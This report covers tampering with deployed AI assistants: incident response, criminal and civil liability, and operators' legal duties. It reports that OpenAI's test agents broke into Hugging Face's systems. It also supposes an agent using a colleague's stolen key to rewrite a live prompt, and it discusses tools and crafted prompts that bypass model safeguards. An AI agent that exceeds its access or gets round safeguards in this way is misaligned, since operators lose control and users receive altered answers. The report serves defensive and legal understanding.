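Suppose Northmoor discovers at 3 p.m. on a Friday that its prompt contains a false sentence about fences. The on-call engineer first stops the harm by switching the assistant off or moving users to separate machines with the last trusted release. The response then has six steps:

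1. Preserve evidence. The team isolates the affected servers and copies their memory and disks before anyone restarts them, since some changes exist only in memory. It also saves the live settings and cancels the nightly restart and any automatic deletion of logs.
2. Freeze changes. Only the response team can release software or edit settings. Otherwise colleagues' well-meant repairs get mixed up with the intruder's edits.
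3. Revoke sessions and keys. The team starts with accounts that can create other accounts. It ends open sessions as well as changing passwords, because a session can remain valid after a password change.
4. Rebuild from known-good copies. New machines load trusted versions of every file and setting, and the team doesn't try to clean the old machines.
5. Identify the affected answers.
6. Tell the people who relied on them.

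In the third step, the team must choose between revoking a stolen login immediately and taking an hour to find all of them so it can revoke them together. If it revokes only one, the intruder may notice and switch to another, but waiting gives the intruder an hour to do more damage. Northmoor should wait only if users are no longer getting false answers and the intruder can't reach anything else that matters. In either case, the team should use the inventory as a checklist, because it could otherwise miss a key, as LiteLLM's staff did.

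For the fourth step, the team has to decide which copies are good. The latest backup may contain the false sentence, and the latest signed release may too if the intruder used two editors' accounts to approve it. The team should find the first suspicious entry in the log, go back to the release before it, and have someone who knows the policies read each later change before the team restores that change. The team should do the same for the retrieval store's source documents.

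The fifth step is manageable if the log of answers includes version hashes. Suppose the false sentence went live at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. An assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day would have given 32,500 answers by 3 p.m. on Friday. If one question in a thousand is about fences, the altered topic, the team would have about 33 answers to check, which two people could read in an afternoon. Without hashes and a reliable start time, the team might have to search months of conversations.

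A keyword search for "fence" would miss a policyholder who wrote "the panels at the back came down". If the log includes the random seeds, the team can find such cases by checking all 32,500 answers against the approved prompt with Karvonen and colleagues' method, then reading the ones that differ most.

In the sixth step, Northmoor should tell each affected policyholder what answer the assistant gave and when, the correct answer, and what to do now. Someone who threw away broken fence panels on false advice may need Northmoor to accept a claim without the usual photographs. If people can use the assistant without logging in, or the operator has already deleted the conversations, a public correction may be the only option. Reporting deadlines, covered under the operator's legal duties, may pass before the team has finished counting the affected policyholders.

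### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face had to carry out much of this response after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its production systems. Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and gained full control of at least one production server. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

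Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security alerts. Only several alerts taken together suggested a compromise. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace their own access tokens. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits the mass replacement of credentials, the practice of replacing servers instead of repairing them, and the use of AI to help reconstruct the incident's timeline.

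The reconstruction covered more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face first sent them to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so the attack data and stolen credentials stayed on its systems. The analysis took hours, and the company says such work would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. Northmoor already runs an open model, but after an attack it would need a copy from outside the affected servers.

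Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also said it had verified that its software packages and container images, the stored files from which programs start, were clean. The second statement is stronger because it implies that someone checked the files and found them unaltered. The strength of the first depends on how thorough the search was, and the disclosure doesn't describe how Hugging Face checked the models. An organisation that downloaded a model during those three days can find out whether its copy was altered by checking it against the publisher's signature or a copy from before 11 July.

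The first notice came out three days after the intrusion ended, while Hugging Face was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer data. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this second account added findings about customer content, and that Hugging Face later corrected the campaign length and dataset description it had given. Dubach considers the uncertainty in the first notice appropriate. Users who read that notice could replace their tokens the same day, eleven days before the fuller account appeared.

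## Criminal and civil liability of the person who tampers

Someone who alters an assistant's answers without permission may face prosecution, a lawsuit from the operator, or both. In the United States, either case would probably be brought under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for Congress, lists the seven kinds of conduct the Act prohibits. The most relevant to tampering are accessing a computer without permission and damaging one.

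### Access and damage

Section 1030(a)(2) of the Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information. Courts have held that the Act covers any computer connected to the internet, according to Thomson Reuters' *Key Issues in Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) Civil Litigation* (2018). An intruder who edits Northmoor's system prompt will normally see the old text first, and so obtains information even without copying it.

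The damage offences fit tampering better. The Act, as published on the US government's GovInfo site with amendments up to October 2020, defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Adding a false sentence to the prompt can therefore be damage even if the assistant stays online. The definition doesn't cover confidentiality, so someone who copies a model's weights and changes nothing has probably committed an access offence but not a damage offence.

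The Act has three damage offences:

- intentionally causing damage without authorisation, by sending a program, information, code or command
- getting into a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage
- getting into a computer without authorisation and causing both damage and loss, even by accident

Intentional damage is the only one of these that can apply to people who had permission to use the system.

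### Van Buren and valid logins

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, looked up a licence plate in a police database in exchange for money. He had a valid login and was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. An appeals court upheld his conviction for exceeding authorised access. In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three (docket *No. 19-783*).

Justice Barrett (2021) explained in *Van Buren v. United States* that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using a permitted database for a bad reason is not enough. LexBlog's *Supreme Court Adopts Narrow Reading of the CFAA* (2021) quotes her term for this test, a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

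A Northmoor prompt editor who takes a bribe to add a false sentence has probably not committed an access offence if the editor's login allows them to open and change the live prompt.

The court did not decide what counts as a gate. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr had urged the justices to base the test on technical limits, but Barrett's opinion did not address the point. A written policy might therefore count too, which matters for an employee who ignores a rule the software doesn't enforce.

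### An administrator who sabotaged his employer

Michael Thomas managed IT operations at ClickMotive, a company that hosted websites. After the company fired a friend of his, he spent a weekend sabotaging its systems. He deleted 625 backup files, forwarded executives' emails to his own account, and entered false contact details so that colleagues would not receive alerts. He also changed a setting so that remote access would be cut off after he resigned. The company spent more than $130,000 to repair the damage.

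Thomas argued that he could not have caused damage without authorisation, because he had full access and his job included deleting files and taking systems offline. The appeals court rejected this argument. Judge Costa (2017) explained in *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* that in the offence of intentional damage, "without authorization" describes the damage and not the access, so permission to delete some files doesn't cover every deletion. ClickMotive had no specific rule about deleting backups, but the court found that no reasonable employee could have thought he was allowed to stop them. Thomas was sentenced to the four months he had already spent in custody, three years of supervision and $131,391 in restitution.

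This decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It came before *Van Buren*, but it probably remains good law, because the phrase the Supreme Court interpreted in that case doesn't appear in the offence of intentional damage. If other courts follow it, a Northmoor platform engineer's ability to change anything will not be a defence by itself.

Prosecutors would still have to prove damage and intent. Costa notes that courts differ on whether damage requires some harm to the system. One court asked whether the system had gained "an unwanted characteristic", and another looked for data that was less complete or less usable. A false phone number should meet either test, but a slight political slant in an assistant that otherwise works well is less certain to.

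Intent could be harder to prove. xAI's head of engineering said that an employee made the February 2025 edit to Grok without review because they thought it was an improvement. An employee who does this has broken a rule but may not have intended any damage.

### Penalties and the operator's claim

A first offence of intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison if it causes one of six harms, and up to one year otherwise. The harms include:

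- losses of at least $5,000 in a year
- damage to ten or more computers in a year
- a threat to public health or safety
- an actual or potential change to someone's medical care

The cost of investigating and restoring the system counts toward the $5,000 threshold. At $250 an hour, 20 hours of work would reach it, so almost any serious investigation will. Tampering that made a hospital's AI assistant give false advice about drug doses could meet the medical test without any financial loss. If an offender intentionally damages a system and recklessly causes a death by doing so, the maximum sentence is life in prison.

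Unauthorised access that involves no damage usually carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

Victims can also sue the offender for compensation and for an injunction ordering the offender to stop. They must show physical injury, damage to certain government systems, or one of the harms above other than damage to ten computers. They must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The discovery date is important because an operator may not find a tampered prompt for months.

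Northmoor could claim the cost of its investigation and rebuilding its servers. A policyholder who threw away broken fence panels on false advice would have a weaker claim under this Act, since Barrett's opinion describes "damage" and "loss" as technological harms, such as corrupted files. The Act also rules out claims for negligently designed software, but other laws may give the policyholder a claim against Northmoor itself.

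### One false phone number, four people

Suppose Northmoor's assistant starts giving policyholders a false number for claims. Four people could each have caused this in a different way. The CFAA covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce, so it could apply if Northmoor had American customers.

| Person | Unauthorised access | Intentional damage | Main difficulty for a prosecutor |
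|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a phished login | Yes | Yes | Identifying and arresting them |
| Employee who bypasses review | Depends on how they did it | Yes, if they meant to cause harm | Proving intent |
| Former employee with a live key | Very likely | Yes | Proving who used the key |
| User who types a crafted prompt | Disputed | Possibly | Showing that they meant to affect other people's answers |

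The outsider had no permission to log in or change the prompt, so both kinds of offence apply. If the number leads to someone who collects bank details, prosecutors could add a wire fraud charge, which doesn't require unauthorised access.

Arresting an outsider can take years. In October 2026 a court in Virginia sentenced Ahmad Umar Agha, a member of the Syrian Electronic Army, to 42 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Syrian Man Sentenced for Wide-Ranging Hacking Conspiracy* (2026) dates the conspiracy to 2011–2014. In 2013 the group said it had hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of an explosion at the White House, which briefly reduced the stock market's value by $136 billion. According to Matishak (2026), in *Syrian Electronic Army hacker gets prison time for attacks on Western targets*, Agha also broke into the systems of a company that hosted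 the US Marine Corps' recruiting website and redirected visitors to propaganda. Prosecutors first charged him in 2014, but the United States did not have him in custody until 2025. The case is a fairly close analogy to tampering with an assistant, because the attackers changed what a trusted source told the public.

The employee's liability depends partly on how they got round the review. If Northmoor has only a written rule that a colleague must review each change, and the employee's login can edit the live prompt anyway, a court might decide that their access was authorized. If the system enforces review and the employee uses a colleague's login to approve their own change, they have used an account they are not allowed to use. An enforced two-person rule therefore makes it easier to prosecute an insider. Either way, an employee who meant to mislead policyholders could be guilty of intentional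 damage.

The former employee might argue that access was still authorized because nobody had revoked the key. This argument is weak, since a working key is not the same as permission, and it does not answer a charge of intentional damage. The Justice Department's *IT Operations Manager Pleads Guilty to Hacking Former Employer* describes a man who logged in to his old employer's network in July 2017, switched off its servers and cleared part of a log. He pleaded guilty to intentional damage, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

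### The Akhter brothers

The prosecution of Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter shows how little time a former employee needs to tamper with a system. The twins worked for a company that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Both had served prison sentences for earlier computer crimes. On 18 February 2025, after discovering Sohaib's conviction, the company fired both in an online meeting.

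The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a timeline. At about 4:50 p.m. the company disabled Sohaib's account and remote connection. Five minutes later he tried to log in and failed, but Muneeb was still connected. At 4:56 Muneeb blocked other users from changing a government database and deleted it. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases.

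Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing firearms, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. He faces up to 21 years, and the court originally planned to sentence him on 9 September. The Justice Department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but doesn't identify which brother it is for. At least one of them was apparently still awaiting sentencing in early December.

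The brothers destroyed data but did not alter any AI system's answers. The definition of damage covers both, and someone with Muneeb's level of access to an AI assistant could have rewritten its prompt in the first minute. Prosecuting such an edit would require logs that the offender had not cleared.

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

An operator can sue before anyone has been charged, and even before it knows whom to sue. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI service to generate prohibited content. That December it filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people, as Paganini (2025) reports in *Microsoft took legal action against crooks*. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

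In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Information Security Buzz describes a group with three tiers: creators who built tools to bypass the service's safeguards, providers who distributed them, and users who generated the content, which included intimate images of people without their consent. In the complaint, Microsoft also accuses one defendant of running a tool with apparently stolen Google keys.

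The suit had some effect before any trial. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some suspected members emailed the company's lawyers to blame one another, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. These were accusations in a civil case. A court order is also of limited use against someone in a country that won't enforce it.

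The stolen keys simplify Microsoft's argument, because nobody had authorised the defendants to use them. The argument is much harder to make against a user with an ordinary account who gets round the same safeguards with a clever prompt.

### Whether a crafted prompt is hacking

*When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024), an article on the legal site Lawfare, argues that deliberately bypassing a model's restrictions can be unauthorised access. It treats the restrictions as a closed gate made of code and compares bypassing them to SQL injection, which Kerr regards as illegal and which CodeWall's agent used on McKinsey's Lilli. On this view, a model's generated answer counts as information obtained from a computer, just as a stored file does. Intent can be clear from the prompt, for example if it ends in a string of odd characters designed to defeat the restrictions.

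Kilovaty acknowledges that it is hard to decide whether a model's restrictions are what Kerr calls a "real barrier" or a mere "speed bump". Kilovaty also notes that the maximum sentence can depend on the value of the information, which is hard to estimate for text that a model has just written.

A stronger objection is that *Van Buren* is about areas of a computer that are off limits to a person, such as files and databases, and there may be no file behind a model's refusal to write something. The refusal is largely a tendency that the model learned in training, and the same request may fail once and succeed the next time. Another is that an assistant is built to accept whatever people type. In a passage that Costa quotes, Kerr argues that flooding a web server with requests isn't unauthorised access, because the server's owner has set it up to accept them. If a court instead treated a breach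 of the terms of use as hacking, it could criminalise people who had only broken a website's rules.

The comparison with SQL injection works best when a prompt gets the assistant to fetch something private. A user who gets Northmoor's assistant to show another policyholder's claim has reached data that is off limits to them, while a user who gets it to write an insulting poem about Northmoor has not.

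Neither example changes what other people read. A user can do that only if the assistant saves something from the conversation. Suppose Northmoor's assistant can save corrections to its retrieval store, and a user gets it to save a false claims number. Prosecutors might not need to prove unauthorised access, because the offence of intentional damage doesn't require it. In the passage Costa quotes, Kerr similarly concludes that the person who flooded the web server with requests can be guilty of damage, even though sending them isn't an access crime.

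By that reasoning, the user who plants a false number could be guilty even if typing a prompt never counts as hacking. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the user meant to impair the system. Someone who was only curious might not have known that the assistant saved anything. Jailbreaking the assistant for a forbidden answer that nobody else sees would rarely count as damage.

### The United Kingdom, the European Union and China

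Other countries' laws cover most of the same conduct, but they draw the lines in different places.

| Law | Closest offence | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentionally impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system | 10 years for most first offences |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3 | An unauthorised act that is meant to impair a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so | 10 years |
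| EU Directive 2013/40, article 5 | Intentionally altering data without right, except in minor cases | Set by each country, but at least 2 years |
| Budapest Convention, article 4 | Intentionally altering data without right | Set by each country |
| China's Criminal Law, article 285 | Illegally controlling a computer system, in serious circumstances | 3 years, or 7 in especially serious cases |
| China's Criminal Law, article 286 | Altering data or interfering with a system's functions, with serious consequences | 5 years, or 15 in especially serious cases |

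Section 3 of the British Act suits tampering particularly well because it mentions the reliability of data. In *Zezev* (2002), an extradition case about the hacking of the news company Bloomberg, the High Court in London held that causing a computer to record a false sender for a message affects the reliability of its data. Putting a false phone number in a retrieval store seems at least as clear a case.

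The British offence also covers recklessness. An employee who knows they aren't allowed to skip review, and sees a risk that their edit will make the answers unreliable, could be guilty even if they hope to improve the assistant. The American offence of intentional damage would probably not cover them. In Britain, an act is unauthorised if the person lacks consent from whoever is responsible for the computer, so the court doesn't have to ask whether the person had access to that part of the system.

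This approach may also make a crafted prompt riskier in Britain. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that a company that accepts email does not consent to messages meant to disrupt its system. Northmoor could similarly argue that it consents to questions from the public but not to text meant to corrupt its retrieval store.

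The EU directive and the Budapest Convention, a 2001 international treaty on cybercrime, require countries to have certain offences in their own law, and prosecutors must bring charges under that national law. Both cover the alteration of data, so tampering can be an offence even if the assistant stays online. The directive's requirement to criminalise access applies only where the offender breaks through a security measure. Its preamble adds that breaking a website's terms of use should not be enough by itself for criminal liability. This favours a user who relies on a crafted prompt, unless a court treats the model's restrictions as a security measure.

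The convention also helps countries preserve evidence for one another and extradite suspects. The United States and the United Kingdom are members, but China is not.

In China, the choice between articles 285 and 286 may depend on whether a tampered assistant still works normally. The Supreme People's Court publishes guiding cases that lower courts should follow. In Guiding Case 145, attackers took control of 113 servers and added gambling pages to websites. This was illegal control under article 285 because the systems kept working. But in Guiding Case 104, local environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into air samplers so that a monitoring system recorded false readings. Courts convicted them under article 286, which carries longer sentences, even though the computers kept running.

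An assistant that gives a false phone number still answers questions, just as the websites still loaded, but like the air monitor it no longer does its job of giving correct information. Both articles also require serious circumstances or consequences, so a small edit that nobody relied on might not be a crime under either.

### When an AI agent does the intruding

Liability under these laws generally depends on what a person knew or intended. Suppose a Northmoor engineer tells an AI agent to reduce complaints about fence claims. The agent finds a colleague's key in a settings file, uses it to log in and rewrites the live prompt, none of which the engineer asked it to do.

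*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Alston & Bird, suggests that the engineer's liability would depend on their instructions and knowledge. If the engineer had told the agent to use the key, the agent would simply be a tool. If the instruction was vague, a court might ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable and whether the engineer had deliberately avoided learning how the agent worked. If nobody could have expected the intrusion, a criminal conviction would be difficult. Earlier warnings, disabled safeguards or excessive permissions would all count against the person in charge. As of July 2026, the guide had found no criminal CFAA cases about autonomous hacking by AI agents.

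OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month during a test with reduced safeguards. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that a company in this position could be liable for recklessly causing damage. It cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread and caused damage without further direction from him.

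The offence of reckless damage still requires that somebody intentionally gained access without authorisation, which weakens this theory. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI says it ran its test in a closed environment, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the company intended the agents to get into an outside system.

Civil courts may be quicker to hold companies responsible. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. The customers had given permission, but Perplexity continued after Amazon told it to stop. Alston & Bird report that a judge granted a preliminary injunction, focusing mainly on Perplexity's conduct after that warning rather than on who had directed each visit. The injunction was on hold in July 2026 while Perplexity appealed.

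## Legal duties of the operator

An operator whose assistant gives altered answers is the victim of a crime, but it may also have broken the law. Some laws require it to secure the system or to report an attack within days or hours. Others may make it compensate people who relied on a false answer. Most of these laws cover only certain operators, and few mention system prompts.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

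Many of the EU AI Act's strictest rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or ambulance dispatch. Most of the security duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that only uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties. Northmoor built its own assistant, so it is the provider.

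The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk. Northmoor's assistant answers questions about damaged homes, so it probably isn't high-risk, but a version that helped price health policies would be.

*Article 15*, the European Commission's official text of the Act's security requirements, contains the rule that comes closest to addressing tampering. Under paragraph 5, high-risk systems must be able to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. The paragraph also lists attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Editing a prompt or routing rule isn't listed, but the general duty covers any attempt to alter outputs.

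Recital 76 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that attackers may exploit "the underlying ICT infrastructure" and that providers should take this into account. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. This one suggests the duty extends to the gateway, the cloud account and the release pipeline. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report on the Commission's original proposal, similarly concluded that the requirement applies to the whole system, not directly to the model. A provider can therefore make up for some model weaknesses with controls elsewhere, such as stronger authentication.

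A regulator would probably reject a provider's argument that phishing exploits a person and not a vulnerability in the system. If a settings page lets one stolen login change every user's answers, the page has a weakness that a better design would remove.

### Whether an insider is a "third party"

The Act doesn't define "third party", though Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties" and a recital in the 2026 law that amended the Act mentions "attacks by third parties". In ordinary legal usage, an employee isn't a third party to their employer. On this reading, Article 15(5) covers an outsider who uses an employee's stolen login, but not the xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025.

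EU data protection law supports a broader reading. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) excludes employees from its definition of "third party" only if they are authorised to process the data. Guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators treat an employee who opens records without permission, for their own purposes, as a third party. By analogy, an employee who bypasses an enforced review would be an unauthorised third party, but one who makes a permitted edit for a bad reason might not be. The courts do not seem to have decided this question.

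Whether the attacker is an employee or someone who has hijacked the employee's account may not matter much in practice. Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity whoever the attacker is. A server also can't distinguish between the two, so most controls that stop the hijacker will also hinder the employee.

### Which duties apply now

Nobody has to comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act yet. The AI Omnibus, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

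According to the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The delay was partly because technical standards were late. Europe's standards bodies are drafting one on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282. If the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that a provider who follows it meets the parts of Article 15 it covers. The draft doesn't create that presumption, but it is a reasonable guide to what regulators will expect.

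Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, applies only to providers of high-risk systems. It is outside the postponed chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in that chapter, so providers probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

Once the duty takes effect, a provider will have to report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and a serious incident. The outer limits run from the day it learns of the incident:

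- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Tampering alone is therefore not a serious incident. A false sentence about fences would almost certainly not qualify, but false advice about drug doses could.

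Under Article 73, the provider must also tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Switching the assistant off or moving users to separate machines before reporting should be compatible with this rule, but repairing the tampered server might not be. The provider can meet the reporting deadline with an incomplete report and complete it after investigating further.

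### The most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires these developers to report serious incidents without undue delay and to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* extends the cybersecurity duty to the model's entire lifecycle where appropriate, including after release.

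Article 55 requires the developer to protect "the model", and a system prompt isn't part of the model. If an intruder edited a leading chatbot's live prompt without changing the weights, the developer could argue that this security duty didn't cover the edit. The Commission could reply that the intruder used the developer's servers, which the duty does cover. Neither argument is clearly right.

Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, describes the code's security chapter as covering cyber, physical and insider risks, so the chapter is clearer about insiders than Article 15. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists encryption of unreleased weights and limits on unmonitored internal access among the required measures. Developers needn't apply these measures to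 a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

That exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It makes less sense for tampering, because a tampered-with assistant with a million users can mislead them just as badly even if a better model is available for download. The chapter's stated aim is to prevent unauthorised release, access and theft, so an operator could follow it carefully and still let one employee rewrite the live prompt.

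The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving the developer's model. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. xAI signed only the code's security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Both companies still have to comply with Article 55.

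### The Commission's powers and first inquiries

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of assistants whose developer also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, and of AI built into very large online platforms. ChatGPT belongs to the first group, and Grok's account on X probably belongs to the second. For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep data. A company that defies an order can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A national authority would supervise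 an operator like Northmoor, which builds on someone else's model.

The AI Office's first inquiries concern the AI agents that broke into other organisations in summer 2026. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents that the office found insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

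Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. That exemption would not help a company whose live assistant was hijacked. The inquiries may still show how much evidence the Commission expects developers to produce about their internal security.

### Rules for infrastructure and software

Two other EU laws apply to model serving because they cover computer systems in general. The NIS2 directive applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, cloud computing and data centres. These organisations must manage security risks, including those from staff and suppliers, and control who has access. A more detailed regulation for cloud companies and some other digital businesses calls for strong authentication for administrator accounts and separate accounts used only for administration.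 NIS2 defines an incident as anything that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether an insider or an outsider caused it.

Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, an organisation that has a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Insurers, which NIS2 doesn't list, come under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has similar duties and a shorter first deadline.

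The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, including software, that companies sell or supply commercially in the EU. Its main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours. A company that sells a model gateway or an inference server is likely to be a manufacturer. Northmoor's website assistant is a service and probably falls outside the Act. If Northmoor put the assistant in a phone app, the app would be a product, and the Act could also cover the servers the app depends on.

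The Omnibus confirms that a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, where the two sets of requirements overlap. A provider could therefore avoid doing some compliance work twice.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This wording explicitly includes insider threats to weights, whereas Article 15 leaves open whether insiders are covered.

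Under California's SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, is a "critical safety incident" that the developer must report only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer has 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If an intruder changed the weights and the model then misled millions of people without physically hurting anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it.

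New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered failures of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit who can modify a model, even if no one had been hurt. It did require evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to California's, so the condition about death or injury appears to apply in New York too. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report.

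A changed system prompt would probably not count as a modification of weights in California or New York. SB 53 defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, and a prompt is text. An adapter is a closer case because it consists of trained numbers. The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt would therefore not have been reportable under SB 53, even if the law had been in force. New York's original wording came closer to covering the edit because someone had bypassed an administrative control, but it would have been hard to show an increased risk of a hundred deaths.

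### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments are voluntary and, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, focus on independent audits and "robust internal controls". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also mentions oversight by company boards.

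The companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord's usefulness against tampering will depend on whether those standards cover changes to live prompts, filters and routing. If they do, an auditor could ask a company to demonstrate that no employee can make such a change alone. If the standards cover only the testing of new models, the audits may never include the control plane.

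The accord has no penalties. But the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that advertised controls it did not have could still face legal action.

### Guidance as a measure of reasonable care

Most operators aren't covered by the rules for frontier developers or high-risk systems. If somebody sues them, the main issue will often be whether they took reasonable care, and a court can use official guidance to help decide what reasonable care required.

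In joint guidance published in 2024, security agencies from five countries told operators to require multi-factor authentication for administrators, have them work from specially secured computers, and verify model files with hashes or signatures. NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI, first published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the institute's general security framework to AI systems. NIST is also developing more detailed control overlays, which draw on the catalogue of controls that includes the two-person rule.

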